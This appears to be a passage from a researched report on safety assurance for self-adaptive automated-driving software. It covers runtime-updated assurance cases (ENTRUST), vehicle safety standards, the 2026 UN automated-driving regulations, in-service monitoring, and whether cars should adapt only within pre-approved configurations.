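Other work in the project checks how good the tests are. *UAMTERS* (2026) applies mutation analysis, in which engineers deliberately introduce small faults and count how many a set of tests reveals. If a set reveals only 70 of 100 planted faults, it would probably miss many real ones too. *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes simulated scenes that force a robot to adapt and that provide dangerous cases for the "Legitimate" step. Such tests can expose a badly built loop before it is used.

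### An argument that changes with the system

An authority that approves machines usually wants an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of software for a heating system. The main claim is that the software is safe at all times. It rests on narrower claims that the control and monitoring functions are both safe and that they are independent of each other. The evidence comes from simulation, testing and a formal proof.

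Such an argument becomes outdated when the software reconfigures itself. The group's method, ENTRUST, divides the argument into a part that engineers complete before release and a part that the managing system completes during operation. One example is an underwater vehicle that measures the sea with several sensors. For every 10 metres it travels, it must take at least 20 accurate measurements and use no more than 120 joules on its sensors. If a sensor's rate changes and the managing system finds no suitable configuration within 2 seconds, the vehicle must stop.

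Engineers can use a model of the managing system to prove beforehand that the system always obeys the stopping rule and never deadlocks (reaches a state where its parts wait for each other forever). They cannot yet prove that the vehicle will meet the measurement and energy requirements, because they don't know how the sensors will perform in the sea, so they leave placeholders in the argument for the missing evidence. When a sensor's rate changes, the managing system updates its model with the new rate, uses PRISM to find a configuration that meets the requirements, and fills in the placeholders with the result.

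Suppose the vehicle travels at 2 m/s with one sensor that takes 5 measurements a second. Each measurement uses 3 joules, and 90% are accurate. Over 10 metres, which takes 5 seconds, the vehicle collects 22.5 accurate measurements and uses 75 joules. If the rate drops to 4 a second, it collects only 18 over the same distance. Slowing to 1.8 m/s raises the number to 20, for about 67 joules, and this calculation becomes the evidence for the new speed.

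Because the software stores every version of the argument, an auditor can later find out why the vehicle was in a particular configuration. A human operator can also review a major change before it takes effect, although a car in traffic could rarely wait for a review.

A more basic obstacle to applying ENTRUST to cars is that Calinescu and colleagues assume the managed system and its requirements are correct, and rely on established methods to show this. In a car, the managed system includes neural networks, and their errors are the main reason for adding a managing system. Cars also have no last resort as safe as those in the group's two examples. The underwater vehicle can usually wait in the water without harming anyone, and the currency-trading software can make no trade.

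### Standards and the new United Nations rules

Car makers use separate standards for hazards caused by faults and hazards that arise without a fault. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers performance limitations and foreseeable misuse, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) connects it directly with unfamiliar inputs and rare events. The Tempe crash falls largely under ISO 21448, because Uber's sensors detected the woman and the software then responded to her as designed. UL 4600, an American standard, covers the assurance case, which the car industry usually calls a safety case. Koopman has written a guide to what a safety case should include under UL 4600, and Schubert and colleagues cite it in their work on choosing what a car should monitor.

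The biggest recent change came on 24 June 2026, when the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* compares the two versions of the rules, which have the same technical requirements. One version, UN Regulation No. 185, falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The other, a global technical regulation, falls under a 1998 agreement whose members decide how to write it into their own law.

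Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the agreement's 62 members on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them, meaning at least 13, object. That seems unlikely, because the June vote was unanimous, and a UN official expects the regulation to enter into force in January 2027 (CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). The United States belongs only to the 1998 agreement. Each member of that agreement is expected to begin adopting some or all of the global regulation, but can give written notice that it is unable to (NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026). The vote therefore places no immediate duty on Waymo's American fleet.

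The two versions rely more on a company's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests, according to meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer must combine simulation, controlled tests and data from real roads, because no single method is sufficient (Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*). This approach suits self-adaptive software fairly well, since one safety argument can cover a range of configurations, while a test drive covers only one. It also depends heavily on how well the authorities can judge a long technical argument written by the company seeking approval.

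### Operating limits, monitoring and updates

The European Union already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which the Commission amended in March 2026. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), the driving system must detect the edge of its operating limits and its own malfunctions, and must handle all normal and reasonably foreseeable traffic within those limits.

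*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) uses the example of automated trucks that drive between depots to work out what a company would have to show about a vehicle leaving its operating limits. The main claim is that a truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves them. To support this, the company has to show that the truck measures the relevant conditions correctly, concludes from them that it is outside its limits, and then carries out a manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition.

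Waymo's failures would have undermined different parts of such an argument. In San Antonio, the software flagged the water but did not stop the car. At the ramp closures in Phoenix, it did not recognise the signs, so the first part of the argument would have failed. That part is also the hardest to prove because it depends on perception.

The global rules also require manufacturers to monitor their systems in operation, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use what they learn, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an account of the draft by the law firm Sidley. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) adds that this monitoring should give early warning when a car responds differently from the version that passed its assessment, including after an over-the-air software update.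 A self-adaptive car will sometimes respond differently on purpose, so its records would have to include the active configuration at every moment for investigators to distinguish an adaptation from a fault.

Much of the detail on software changes is unfinished. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation (FIA), describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework. A list of further work for the UN group includes system updates and their thresholds, the practicalities of in-service monitoring, and remote assistance (GlobalAutoRegs). Separate proposals concern how manufacturers extend an existing approval to new software for cars already on the road (GlobalAutoRegs). These discussions are about updates that a manufacturer prepares and sends out. No authority could review a change that a car makes within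 seconds, so the approved safety case would presumably have to cover every such change from the start.

### Use in industry and tests on real machines

Some companies use self-adaptive software, including the two robot companies in *Software variability in service robotics*, but nobody has a reliable figure for how many do. *Self-Adaptation in Industry* (2022) invited 355 practitioners in 21 countries to take part in a survey between November 2020 and July 2022. The researchers found them through their own professional networks, which probably include more companies interested in self-adaptation than a random sample would. The survey is therefore much better evidence of how practitioners use self-adaptation than of how common it is.

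Little of the research on assurance has been tested on roads. Vázquez and colleagues altered probabilities in a model, Nylænder and colleagues used simulated vessels, and Calinescu and colleagues built proof-of-concept software for an underwater vehicle and a trading system. Other parts of the managing system have at least run on physical machines, such as MarMot's small rover and the drones used to test AESOP.

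RoboSAPIENS may produce better evidence because it has access to four industrial robotic systems, including a fleet of mobile robots that move through confined spaces (*Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (2026)) and a robot that takes laptops apart. In 2025, its industrial partners were still building the MAPLE-K loop into their machines. Even a good result would apply only partly to cars, because a robot that is unsure about a laptop screw can stop, and it can repeat the task hundreds of times while engineers count its mistakes.

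### Approved bounds or wider adaptation

If engineers want to release a self-adaptive car soon, they have good reasons to freeze its neural networks during the drive and let the managing system choose only among configurations they have assessed. Suppose the managing system can set four speed limits and three following distances, and can allow or forbid lane changes. That makes 24 configurations and 552 possible switches between them, few enough to test every switch in simulation.

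Frozen networks also keep the driving software the same across a fleet. If each of the 4,488 cars in Waymo's November recalls retrained itself on the road, there could soon be 4,488 versions of the software, and a safe mile in one car would be weaker evidence that the others are safe. In *ContinualDrive*, retraining did not measurably improve the planners even when they had human demonstrations to learn from, which is another reason for caution.

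Bounds alone do not make a car safe. A low speed limit may be sensible in fog but dangerous on a clear freeway, so engineers have to assess each configuration together with the conditions in which the car may use it. They will also have little evidence from the road about rarely used configurations. One that was active for 1% of Waymo's 170 million driverless miles would have been used for 1.7 million miles, which by Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic is far too few to show anything about deaths.

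One argument for wider adaptation is that the approved responses may not cover every surprise a managing system is meant to handle. If none fits, the car has to stop or ask for help, which went badly when hundreds of cars did so at once during the San Francisco power outage. A frozen network also keeps making the same mistakes until the next update, which took Waymo weeks or months.

ENTRUST and Simplex suggest a compromise in which an authority approves the safety requirements and the procedure for checking them, then allows any configuration that passes, including ones no engineer has considered. Safety would then depend on the check, so the check must not rely on the part that has changed. Bansal and colleagues' lidar detector could guard against collisions with stationary obstacles while the planner adapts, because it depends on neither the planner nor a neural network. Adapting a perception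 network whose output also feeds the safety check would be much riskier, since one bad change could cause an error and also prevent the check from detecting it.

This compromise covers only the dangers that a trusted check can detect. A simple geometric check can detect a lorry in the lane, but a car cannot check whether it may pass a school bus without first recognising the bus and its stop arm. For such rules, bounded adaptation is currently more defensible, with engineers retraining and testing the networks between releases.

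Developers could gather evidence for wider adaptation without putting anyone at risk by running an adapting copy of the software in the car without letting it control the car. Engineers could then compare its planned paths with those of the frozen version over millions of miles. The comparison would show how often adaptation makes a plan worse, but not how other drivers would have reacted to the changed plans, so developers would still need to run a trial on closed roads afterwards.
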